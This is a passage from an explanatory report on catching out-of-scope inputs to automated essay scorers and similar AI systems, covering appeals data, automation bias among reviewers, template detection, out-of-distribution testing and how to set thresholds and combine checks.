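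Even with that breakdown, the figures would not be error rates, because schools choose which answers to send. GovTech reports that Dallas limited its requests because it paid $50 for each test whose score did not improve. In 2024 it sent 4,600 tests, and about 44% came back with higher scores. A district that picks the most doubtful cases will get many scores raised, however accurate the scorer is overall. Statewide, corrections doubled between 2025 and 2026 while requests tripled, so the share that succeeded fell from about 31% to 21%, most likely because schools had begun to send less obvious cases. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that media coverage and conversations among superintendents had made more districts aware of the process.

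Chance also raises scores on appeal. In the 2024 random sample, two readers gave an essay the same score on a given criterion only 60% to 74% of the time. Suppose an essay deserves a 2, but readers sometimes give it a 1 or a 3. Schools will appeal the 1s, and a second reader will usually give a higher score, no matter who gave the first score. People also score harder answers to begin with, because the engine sends them the ones for which its confidence is low.

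Schools also appeal only to raise marks, because none will pay to have one lowered, so an off-topic essay that receives a 4 does not appear in these figures. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed. This is not an error rate either, because most of those answers were never read a second time.

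A separate review in Texas did not depend on complaints. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that experts rescored words, phrases and numbers that pupils had typed in more than 1.6 million reading exams. About 27,200 pupils (1.7%) gained credit, twice as many as through the appeals. The automated engine had graded none of these answers. Systematic checks can therefore find mistakes that appeals miss, including ones the engine did not make.

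Extending such checks to every essay would be expensive. An agency spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, add $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay the results.

### A fault that a teacher noticed

In 2025, a technical fault led an automated system to misgrade about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some pupils' scores did not match their essays. A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third essay had received zero out of seven but deserved a six. The state told its contractor, which had the affected essays rescored by early August.

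These were ordinary essays on the set questions, so the case is evidence about oversight, not scope. It shows the limits of two of the arrangements. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, the state education department's account of the 2024 tests, explains that an essay goes to a person if the automated system can't score it. That rule can't help when the system returns a wrong score with no sign of trouble.

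People also scored 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the misgraded essays, yet the department says it learned of the fault during the period when districts can report problems. Perhaps this is because 140 bad scores among 75,000 hardly change the average agreement between people and the machine. A six-point gap on a seven-point scale would stand out if somebody looked for it, so a reviewer should examine the largest disagreements individually as well as the average.

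The teacher succeeded because they knew the pupils' work and saw the scores in time to correct them. But an employer who receives a stranger's interview score has nothing to compare it with.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee an independent judgement, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should overrule it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on this in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

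| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares bad advice with good advice and has no baseline without advice, so correct suggestions may account for part of the gap. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product with a 30% error rate would probably lose its users' trust.

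A newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few readers, but the experiment shows that false AI findings can also lead people to see disease that isn't there.

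A reviewer who sees "3 out of 5" beside an out-of-scope essay may read the essay as a mediocre answer to the question about cars. The obvious remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. In Texas, human scorers never see the engine's score. Simply warning reviewers is less promising. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

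When the score is hidden, reviewers lose the benefit of correct suggestions. That loss is easier to accept for a scope check than for a diagnosis, because an examiner needs no machine score to see that an essay is about school uniforms. If the examiner's mark and the machine's differ widely, a second examiner can settle the case.

### What the hand-off message should contain

Reviewers usually receive a message with each flagged case, and its content can affect their accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied people classifying wildlife photographs that an AI system had declined to decide on. The researchers varied whether people were told that the system had deferred to them and whether they saw its prediction. People were more accurate when they were told about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

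For the exam board, that favours a message such as "The system has not scored this answer. Please read it from the beginning" over "Suggested score: 2, low confidence". Wildlife photographs are very different from essays, so the board should try both messages on its own examiners before choosing one.

Deciding when to tell examiners why an essay was flagged is harder. An examiner who reads "possibly off-topic" may start to see a valid but unusual essay as off-topic, but one who gets no reason may mark the essay for grammar and never compare it with the question. The board could first ask every examiner whether the text is an essay on the set question, and show the reason for the flag only after they answer.

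### Staying alert when problems are rare

The aneurysm readers and Dratsch's radiologists saw many wrong suggestions in a short session. But a reviewer who checks a random sample of exam scripts may go days without seeing anything out of scope, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers who searched cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

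Reader studies in medicine often can't measure this effect, because they need plenty of positive cases to produce usable results. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, to study how such a high share affects radiologists. In ordinary screening, the share is below one in a hundred. A reviewer's accuracy in a test full of problems may therefore overstate their accuracy at work.

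Airport security partly remedies this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. Screeners then find weapons more often, and their managers learn which ones each screener misses. The exam board could likewise mix its existing test inputs, the essays on free buses and the half-valid texts, into examiners' ordinary work. If an examiner catches all 30 planted essays, the true miss rate for essays of that kind is probably below about 10%, by the same arithmetic as for the scorer.

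The planted cases should resemble real problems and change often, or examiners will learn to recognise them. They should also include odd but valid essays, since an examiner who expects to be tested may become too suspicious. The board must remove every planted essay before it publishes results.

### When there is too much to read

Heavy workloads make the other weaknesses worse. OpRaise warns that work pressure may encourage markers to defer to AI marks when they shouldn't. An examiner with two minutes per essay can check whether it answers the question, but one with 20 seconds will probably look at the first paragraph and accept the AI's mark. In spring 2024, people in Texas scored about 2.7 million reading answers, so a system that automates most of the scoring can still need many human scorers.

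The usual reply is to limit how many cases each reviewer handles in a day and to make the flag more selective, so that reviewers see fewer valid cases. This also helps them stay alert, because more of the cases they read will be real problems. But an operator can't meet the limit by releasing unread cases with their machine scores, because there was already reason to doubt those cases. They have to stay unscored until a person can read them, even if that delays the results.

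## Whether a passed test covers inputs nobody foresaw

Suppose the exam board's system withholds the score from every test input in all ten families and scores every control as usual. The board would like to announce that its system fails safely on out-of-scope essays in general.

Some people think passing a broad enough test justifies the claim that a system will fail safely on inputs nobody foresaw. Every test is a sample, they argue, and nobody expects a drug trial to include every future patient. They would be surprised if a system that refused to score poems, recipes, German essays and random words then scored a page of chess moves.

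Others accept the result only for the kinds of input tested. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might submit to a scorer, whereas a drug trial can recruit from the people who will take the drug. *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers* (2013) acknowledges that designers of essay scorers "cannot always anticipate the full diversity of inputs they will receive".

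### Memorised templates in an English test

The best practical evidence comes from the Pearson Test of English, which can affect access to jobs, education and residence. Some candidates memorise templates, which are ready-made essays with gaps for the topic. Templates contain advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and few mistakes, so an automated scorer may rate them highly.

The exam board's seven conditions don't exclude a template, because it is continuous English prose of the right length and addresses the question once the candidate has typed "banning cars" into the gaps. None of the ten families contains a template either, so even a perfect test result would be no evidence about templates. The board would first have to notice them and add a condition that the essay is the candidate's own work.

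*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's detector, which compares each answer with the question and with a list of known templates. The templates are cut into short pieces so that the detector can also catch candidates who mix several of them. A classifier then uses the number and share of words that match neither the question nor the templates. The researchers avoided models that learn phrases directly, because those tend to memorise the templates in their training data. Staff can add a template to the list without retraining the classifier.

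Experts labelled 319 answers as having little or no templating, some, or a lot, and the detector was meant to flag those with a lot. The researchers built it with 213 answers and tested it on the other 106. In the test, it flagged 32 of the 55 answers with a lot of templating (58.2%) and none of the 51 with less. Among the answers used to build it, it had flagged 70.9% of those with a lot.

With so few answers, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 6%, and the share of templates found could be between about 45% and 70%. The detection rate was low partly because Pearson would rather miss a template than penalise an honest candidate, but also because some of the missed answers contained templates that were not on the list.

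The experts' labels were also uncertain. On a separate set of 4,000 answers, two readers judged whether each contained any templating and agreed on 77.25%. Given how often each reader answered yes, they would have agreed on about 59% by chance. Kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.7725 − 0.5897) / (1 − 0.5897) = 0.446

That is only moderate agreement. Readers often gave a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognised it only after seeing nearly identical language several times. This weakens the case for human review, because a single templated essay can look ordinary and the problem becomes obvious only when somebody compares many answers.

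After Pearson released the first version, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had switched to new templates. Recent answers confirmed this, as did social media posts claiming that "PTE banned templates". Detection spiked after each new release and then declined again. Pearson has withheld the percentages and dates, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

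A falling flag rate is ambiguous without this extra evidence. Suppose 20% of candidates use templates and the detector finds 60% of them, so it flags 12% of answers. If the rate drops to 6%, half of the template users may have started writing their own essays or switched to templates the detector can't find. There are signs of both at Pearson, since online videos increasingly warn that a template alone will not earn a high score.

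The decline happened because people learned to avoid the check. A pupil who uploads a blank file by accident is not trying to avoid it, so a good result on blank files should last longer, at least until the exam software changes.

### Two essays with the same confidence

*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a limit on any system that uses a single number to decide whether to answer. Its experiments test models that answer questions about images, but the proof applies to any scorer.

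Suppose an essay scorer reports a confidence of 0.82 both for a good essay on banning cars, which it should mark, and for a good essay on school uniforms, which it should refuse. With a threshold of 0.8 it marks both, and with a threshold of 0.9 it refuses both. Any fixed rule that uses only the confidence must treat the two essays alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The number of errors depends on how many off-topic essays get the same confidence as on-topic ones. If 1,000 essays have a confidence of 0.82 and 20 of them are off-topic, marking them all produces 20 errors and refusing them all produces 980. No rule based on confidence alone can be expected to make fewer than 20 errors on these essays.

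This is close to a truism, and it does not tell an operator how often such ties occur. Another result in the paper bears more directly on what a passed test proves. Suppose the board chooses a threshold *t*, and 2% of the test essays above it should have been refused. The board can expect the same error rate in use only if it assumes something like this:

P_live(should refuse | confidence ≥ *t*) = P_test(should refuse | confidence ≥ *t*)

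Without an assumption that connects live essays to tested ones, the live error rate could be anything. If essays written from a popular new template make up half of those above the confidence threshold, and the scorer gets them all wrong, the error rate above the threshold will be at least 50%, even though neither the scorer nor the threshold has changed.

The proof does not rule out using additional signals. A topic check would separate the essay on cars from the one on uniforms, even though both have a confidence of 0.82. The problem would then remain only for inputs that match on both topic and confidence, such as an honest essay on cars and a templated one with the same confidence.

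Extra signals can help or hurt, depending on how they are used. Prakash and colleagues measured how a model's answers and confidence changed when they degraded the image, replaced it with a blank or altered the prompt. On a test of visual illusions, these measurements improved a classifier's score at identifying the kind of error from 0.634 to 0.769, where 0.5 is chance. But three simple formulas for combining the measurements with the model's confidence made the confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For one model, the ranking score fell from 0.81 to 0.73 even with the best formula. They did not test combinations learned from data, and they do not reject thresholds whose assumptions hold.

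Some assumptions would justify a claim about all foreign inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the case where every foreign input is more than a fixed distance from every valid one. A system that accepted only inputs within that distance of a known valid example would never accept a foreign input, and it would wrongly reject valid inputs less often as it collected more examples. They also prove that no method can work in every case if valid and foreign inputs do not overlap but have no minimum gap between them.

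Essays have no such gap, since an essay on free buses may be closer to some valid essays than those are to one another. But the board can make a general claim about conditions that a simple rule can check. It knows from reading its length rule that the check rejects every text of 149 words, including kinds nobody has imagined. It has no comparable rule for whether an essay addresses the question, so its evidence on that covers little beyond the families it has tested.

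### Keeping one family back

A fairer test of unforeseen inputs is to build the checks on some families of inputs and measure them on a family the builders have never seen. The exam board could give its builders nine families and hold back the poems until the end, so that the builders can't use them to train a classifier or choose a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar images, likewise keeps the foreign categories used for training and tuning separate from those used for testing.

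In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) trained image classifiers to tell valid pictures from those in one foreign collection, then tested them on another. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the collection used in training but averaged 68% on the new one, where guessing would score 50%. Methods with more freedom to fit their training examples generally had the most inflated results under the usual test, which uses the same foreign collection for training and testing.

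Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a larger version with 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 collections. The detectors used a language model's internal features to tell the two kinds apart. In ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-back prompts from the same collections, one detector scored 0.997 on the same scale as before. When Fomin instead withheld each whole collection from training in turn and tested on it, the detector scored 0.912. Across four language models, withholding whole collections lowered the score by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

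The drop from 0.997 to 0.912 means that the detector ranked a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.3%, nearly thirty times as often. Fomin found that a separate classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A detector could therefore do well on familiar collections by learning, for example, that office emails are harmless.

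*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) comes closest to the board's situation. Hao, who works at ETS, trained detectors to recognise AI-written answers to two questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Such answers are out of scope for a test of the candidate's own writing. Hao trained each detector on human essays and essays from one OpenAI model. The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini all scored above 0.8 on essays from the other four models, but they generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5.

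A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognised all seven very well. Hao recommends this approach, along with regular retesting. For the board's question, this result is weaker evidence than the others, because the detector was trained on essays from every model in the test and might still fail on essays from a new model.

A passed test sometimes does cover new kinds of input. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on answers from five other language models, as long as the questions came from the same collection. This supports the more optimistic side, but an operator can't easily predict which new inputs a passed test will cover. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied Fomin's procedure to 29 collections and found that accuracy varied between withheld collections with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points,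 compared with about one point in ordinary cross-validation.

With variation that large, a single withheld family may give a good or bad result by luck. The board should therefore withhold each family in turn and publish the worst result beside the average. By the usual sample-size arithmetic, a system that passes on ten families out of ten could still fail on about a quarter of all families. That calculation assumes the ten were drawn at random, when in fact somebody had to think of each one.

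Results can also differ within what looks like a single family of inputs. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied photographs of skin lesions, some marked with ink. A common distance-based detector scored 31.5% higher at detecting images with red ink than those with black ink. Most of the 40 detection methods they tried on medical and industrial images did worse when a mark's colour differed from that of the feature the classifier was meant to examine.

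A tester might reasonably treat "ink on the skin" as one family and test it with only red marks. The detector could pass and then miss black ones. The tester might not guess that black was harder to detect, since it looks less like a lesion and should stand out more.

### Testing after launch

Practitioners reply that no test before launch can establish whether a system will fail safely on inputs nobody foresaw, so operators should keep testing it while it is in use. Operators can sample live inputs, plant known out-of-scope cases among them, and add every new kind of failure to the test set.

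Of these practices, only sampling live inputs can directly reveal a kind of input nobody imagined. A random sample also comes from the inputs the operator cares about, so the operator needs to assume only that the coming weeks will resemble the recent past. In spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency, staff monitored each day how the engine and the human scorers performed on every question. They also used the first human scores from the random sample to retrain the engine during the test period, so that it reflected how pupils were writing that year.

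However, a sample may contain no example of a rare family, and a reader may not recognise a template the first time they see it. The board could also search for long passages that many answers share. Pearson has developed an automatic process for finding new templates, but Samant and colleagues do not describe how it works.

Before using a new version, Pearson's team also reads some of the answers that version flags, to avoid penalising candidates unfairly. This can reveal answers flagged by mistake, but not answers the version should have flagged and didn't.

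Planted cases test whether the system still catches what it caught before. Pearson's *Understanding Validity* describes this practice for human scorers, who receive answers that have known scores but look like any other live answer. A scorer who makes too many mistakes can be temporarily locked out or given another set of calibration answers. The exam board could do the same with its AI scorer by submitting essays on free buses through the page that schools use. Unlike a laboratory test of the scorer alone, this would test the whole route from file upload to examiner.

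Suppose the board plants ten essays a day, and a software update gives the system a 50% chance of missing each one. The chance that it still catches all ten the next day is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰), so the board would almost certainly notice. If the update gives the system only a 5% chance of missing each essay, the chance that it catches them all is about 60% over a day but only about 3% over a week (0.95⁷⁰), so the board would probably see a miss within days. But planted essays come from known families, so a perfect record is no evidence about how the system handles new families.

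When a live input wrongly gets an ordinary score, the board can collect or write similar inputs, add matching controls and make them a permanent test family. Later tests will then show whether the repair works and whether an update has undone it, but not what candidates will try next, as Pearson's repeated declines illustrate. Once the builders have used the new family to improve a check, the board can no longer use it as a withheld family.

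Someone has to read the failures to decide which family each belongs to. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors separated several kinds of foreign image from valid ones, but gave those kinds such similar scores that they were hard to tell apart. A rise in flagged essays could therefore alert the board to a problem without identifying it.

The board can also run a new check on answers it has already scored. Texas rescored every answer after retraining its engine and sent the newly flagged ones to people. This is easy before the results go out. But the operator of a language test may discover a template months after a candidate has used the certificate to get a job or a visa, so the operator should decide in advance how far back to look and how a candidate can contest the finding.

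## How to set thresholds and combine the layers

The exam board still has to decide how readily each check should refuse an essay. Strict checks stop anything doubtful, including some valid essays, while loose checks let most doubtful essays through, so some out-of-scope ones get an ordinary mark. Those who favour strict checks argue that a pupil can complain about a refusal, whereas nobody may ever notice that an out-of-scope essay was marked as normal. Those who favour loose checks reply that nearly every essay is valid, so strict checks mostly inconvenience pupils who have done nothing wrong. The two sides can disagree even when they accept the same error rates, because they weigh the two errors differently.

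### Counting flags and misses

Suppose 100,000 essays come in and 1,000 of them are out of scope. The scope check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 valid essays. It raises 950 + 4,950 = 5,900 flags, of which only 16% are correct, and misses 50 out-of-scope essays. Most of the flags are wrong because valid essays outnumber out-of-scope ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on valid essays produces more false flags than correct ones.

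If the developers could cut wrong flags to 0.1% without losing any catches, the check would flag only 99 valid essays, and 91% of its 1,049 flags would be correct. A narrow check can achieve this, as the Babel detector did when it flagged about one live essay in 4,800. With a broader check, fewer wrong flags usually mean more misses. Suppose the looser setting, with 0.1% wrong flags, catches only 60% of out-of-scope essays. The strict setting would then stop 350 more silent failures but wrongly flag 4,851 more valid essays, or about 14 for each additional failure it prevents. The strict setting is better only if one silent failure does more harm than 14 wrong flags, which is Chow's comparison of harms applied to a scope check.

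The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. If an examiner spends two minutes on each flagged essay, the 5,900 flags take about 197 hours and the pupils never notice. If a hiring tool silently drops everyone it flags, 14 applicants lose their chance for each undeserved score it stops. An operator can therefore make a strict gate more defensible by treating flagged people better, without changing the threshold.

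The right threshold also depends on how common out-of-scope inputs are, which can vary greatly for a single scorer. Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, tested a network that sorts photographs into 184 skin disorders. Disorders that the network had never learned appeared in 35 (10.3%) of 340 teledermatology images taken by patients and in 17 (1.3%) of 1,282 images from an internet skin cancer forum. With the board's 95% and 5% rates, about 69% of flags would be correct in the teledermatology set and about 20% in the forum set.

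Some operators set the threshold by workload instead. In Texas, an answer goes to a person if the engine's confidence is in the lowest 10%. This makes staffing easier to plan, but the rule flags about a tenth of answers however many are doubtful. In spring 2024, the Texas Education Agency applied the rule to two versions of the engine, one from before retraining and one from after, and sent people any answer that either version flagged. As a result, the share of essays flagged for low confidence exceeded 10% on every question and reached 24.3% on one seventh-grade question.

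### Loose and strict gates in eye screening

RetinaLyze, a commercial program that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease, can return a grey result when a photograph is too poor to read. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues tested it in ten Danish general practices (*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, 2026). It never returned a grey result, although human checkers judged 18.6% of the photographs ungradable.

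RetinaLyze's results on ungradable photographs give only weak support for loose gates. The researchers compared the program's results for 62 eyes with specialists' grading of new photographs of the same eyes, and the two agreed 58 times. But only four of those eyes had the disease, so a program that reported "no disease" for every eye would also have been right 58 times. RetinaLyze found two of the four eyes with the disease.

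*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a similar gate at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI system rejected only four of those 50. It rejected none of the 21 ungradable eyes with cataracts, which cloud the lens. A rejection might have prompted someone to look for the reason.

Other gates are too strict. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies of AI eye screening. In Thailand's national programme, the system judged too many photographs ungradable, and specialists who reviewed its referrals considered only 387 of 602 (64%) justified. An American study in the same review suggests that a second attempt can reduce refusals without changing the threshold. At primary care sites, 90%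 of eyes were gradable at the first attempt, and 97% when staff could dilate the pupils and try again.

### Who gets turned away

Wrong flags affect some groups of people more than others. In *Retinograd-AI*, Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues (2025) built a quality gate for retinal images of patients with inherited eye diseases. Experts considered 112 of the 133 test images gradable and the other 21 ungradable. The gate wrongly rejected 8 of the 112 and wrongly accepted 4 of the 21. The researchers then ran it on 136,631 images from a London eye hospital.

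| Group | Images rated gradable |
|---|---|
| Patients under 15 | 39.0% |
| Patients aged 50 to 70 | 80.2% |
| Asian or Asian British patients | 67.7% |
| White patients | 80.2% |
| Patients with a disease-causing variant in the gene *RDH12* | 27.1% |
| Patients with one in the gene *PRPH2* | 93.1% |

Many of these refusals may be correct, because children are hard to photograph and *RDH12* damages the retina early in life. Without expert labels for the whole collection, nobody can tell which refusals were correct. The gate does remove images that a later program handles badly. That program, which guesses the faulty gene, had the right one among its top five guesses for 68.9% of accepted images and 33.8% of rejected ones. But a child with an *RDH12* variant will probably have their images rejected at every visit, and Naik and colleagues warn that such filters can exclude some groups disproportionately.

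Skin colour raises a similar concern. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, found that detectors were better at recognising unfamiliar images when the patient had darker skin. The researchers suspect that the detectors were partly reacting to dark skin itself, which was rare in the training data. If so, the detectors would also flag valid images of dark skin more often. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a fundamental tension between fairness and this kind of detection, which is designed to pick out whatever is rare.

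People with rare anatomy can be badly served whether a system rejects their scans or scores them. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues asked 25 models simple questions about 200 medical images, such as how many kidneys a scan shows. The models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare variants, while medical students scored 91% and 83%. When the two kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. Leading models given the option to answer "unsure" used it for only 2.5% of the rare cases, so sending "unsure" answers to a person would have caught almost none of these patients.

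A gate that prompts a model to say whether anything looks atypical would not help much. When Mayer and colleagues tried this, the models called most of the typical images atypical too. Even when the best model correctly called an image atypical, it named the relevant feature only 34% of the time. The study measured wrong answers rather than wrong refusals, but its results suggest that such a gate would refuse many ordinary patients and often give the wrong reason. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, a common form of kidney fusion, so a hospital that scans 100,000 people would see around 200 such patients. They are in scope for any tool that accepts abdominal scans of adults.

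Pupils who write in unusual ways may also be scored unfairly. In The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, a former Texas grader said that a pupil could once get full credit for a fantasy story, and doubted that a machine would reward flowery prose fairly. In spring 2024, the state's engine flagged 29,689 essays for unusual scores. Experts gave about 72% of them at least some credit for ideas, which those pupils would have lost under an automatic zero. Because an expert read every flagged essay, the flags took up some of the state's time but didn't lose pupils any marks.

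By contrast, the network had no right answer for the patients behind the 10.3% of teledermatology images, so refusing them would be correct. They still need a dermatologist for their skin complaint, though, and a bare refusal feels the same to them as a wrongful one.

An overall rate of wrong flags can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the board's 99,000 valid essays come from pupils who write unusually, and the scope check flags 600 of them. If it also flags 4,350 of the other 98,000, the overall rate is 5%, but the rate for pupils who write unusually is 60%. The board should therefore measure wrong flags separately for each group it can identify, using enough controls from each to give a meaningful result.

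### Two checks with the same blind spot

The board's 5,900 flagged essays now go to examiners. Some examiners will let an out-of-scope essay through, from automation bias or because they have learned that five in six flags are wrong. If they let through a tenth of the 950 out-of-scope essays that the check caught, 95 of those will still get a mark. With the 50 that the check missed, the system scores 145 out-of-scope essays.

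Engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires it, because no single technique is reliable enough. The paper uses the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. It is difficult to estimate how often they will line up.

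Suppose the board adds a second check that catches 80% of out-of-scope essays when tested alone. If its misses are unrelated to those of the scope check, it catches 80% of the 50 essays the scope check missed and leaves 10. If it tends to miss the same essays as the scope check and catches only 20% of the 50, it leaves 40.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives the general formula:

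P_residual ≈ P₀ × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N

Here P₀ is the chance of harm with no barriers, and each q is the chance that one barrier fails when needed. For the board, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 essays. The formula holds only if the barriers fail independently. According to the paper, a shared cause of failure can remove much of the protection that extra barriers seem to offer.

A second check also wrongly flags some valid essays. In the table, we assume that it flags 5% of them, independently of the scope check.

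| Arrangement | Valid essays flagged | Out-of-scope essays missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope check alone | 4,950 | 50 |
| Either check can flag, unrelated misses | about 9,650 | 10 |
| Either check can flag, shared blind spots | about 9,650 | 40 |
| Both checks must flag, unrelated misses | about 250 | 240 |

If examiners still score a tenth of the out-of-scope essays they receive, flagging an essay when either check fails it reduces the total number of out-of-scope essays scored from 145 to 109 if the checks' misses are unrelated, but only to 136 if they are shared. With shared misses, the board would send about 4,700 more valid essays to examiners to prevent nine silent failures. Helping examiners catch out-of-scope essays would prevent more, since examiners account for 95 of the 145. The board could also send an essay to an examiner when either check flags it, but ask the school for a new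 file only when both do.

Different language models often seem to fail on the same inputs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, not the 99.99% expected with independent errors. A majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

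Kohli measured how far two models err on the same items with a statistic called phi, which is 0 for unrelated errors. For two checks that miss shares *a* and *b* of the out-of-scope inputs:

φ = (share that both miss − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

In the board's pessimistic case, *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.20 and both checks miss 0.04, so φ is 0.03/0.087, or about 0.34. Kohli's models averaged 0.39, so that case is quite realistic. From the average, Kohli also calculated how many independent votes *k* judges are worth:

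effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 14% with finer groups. Some pairs of models were also much less alike than others, with phi ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. An operator who wants two models should therefore check how often they share errors, as well as how accurate each one is.

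Combined checks are more reliable when they examine different things. Two models that read the same essay can both mistake an essay on free buses for one on banning cars. A program that looks up which question paper the school opened doesn't read the essay, so fluent writing cannot affect its result. It will catch a whole class that received the wrong paper but not a pupil who ignored the right one, so the board needs both kinds of check. If two checks use the same transcript or file header, one error in it can make both fail.

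To measure shared misses, the tester has to run every check on every out-of-scope test input, including those that an earlier check would have stopped, and record the results in a table with a row for each input and a column for each check. The tester can then compare the share of one check's misses that the other catches with the other's overall catch rate. In the board's example, these are 20% and 80%. A test with 1,000 out-of-scope essays would produce 50 misses, enough for a margin of error of about 14 points, but a test with 300 would produce only about 15. Because small tests produce so few misses, it is worth saving every known miss and trying each new check on the collection. Examiners should read those essays too, since what misleads a program may also mislead them.

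### An order for the layers

Suppose check A costs *a* per input and stops a share *r*, while check B costs *b* and stops a share *s*. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *r*)*b* on average, because B sees only what A lets through. Running B first costs *b* + (1 − *s*)*a*. A should therefore go first when

*a*/*r* < *b*/*s*

The check with the lowest cost per input stopped goes first. If a format check costs a hundredth of a cent per essay and stops 1% of essays, it costs one cent per essay stopped. A language model that costs one cent per essay and stops 6% costs about 17 cents per essay stopped. An examiner who costs $2 per essay and finds 1% out of scope costs $200 per essay stopped. This ordering assumes that the essays one check stops don't affect the rate at which the others stop essays, but the costs differ so much that the order would rarely change.

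| Layer | What it examines | What happens to an input it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Format and language checks | The file, its length and its language | The sender hears why and can send it again |
| Scope check | The content, compared with the stated scope | A person reads it |
| Scorer with abstention | The scorer's own uncertainty | A person scores it |
| Human review | Everything stopped above, plus a random sample | The person enters a score or "not scored" |
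| Appeal | The result, as the person affected sees it | Somebody new reviews the case |

This order also gives pupils better explanations. A blank file would fail a topic check, but a pupil who is told "off topic" won't think to upload the file again.

The random sample should come from all incoming responses. Texas draws its sample only after its rules have assigned automatic zeros, so the sample cannot show how often those zeros are wrong. In spring 2024, it contained 9.0% of all essays, about a tenth of those left after the automatic zeros.

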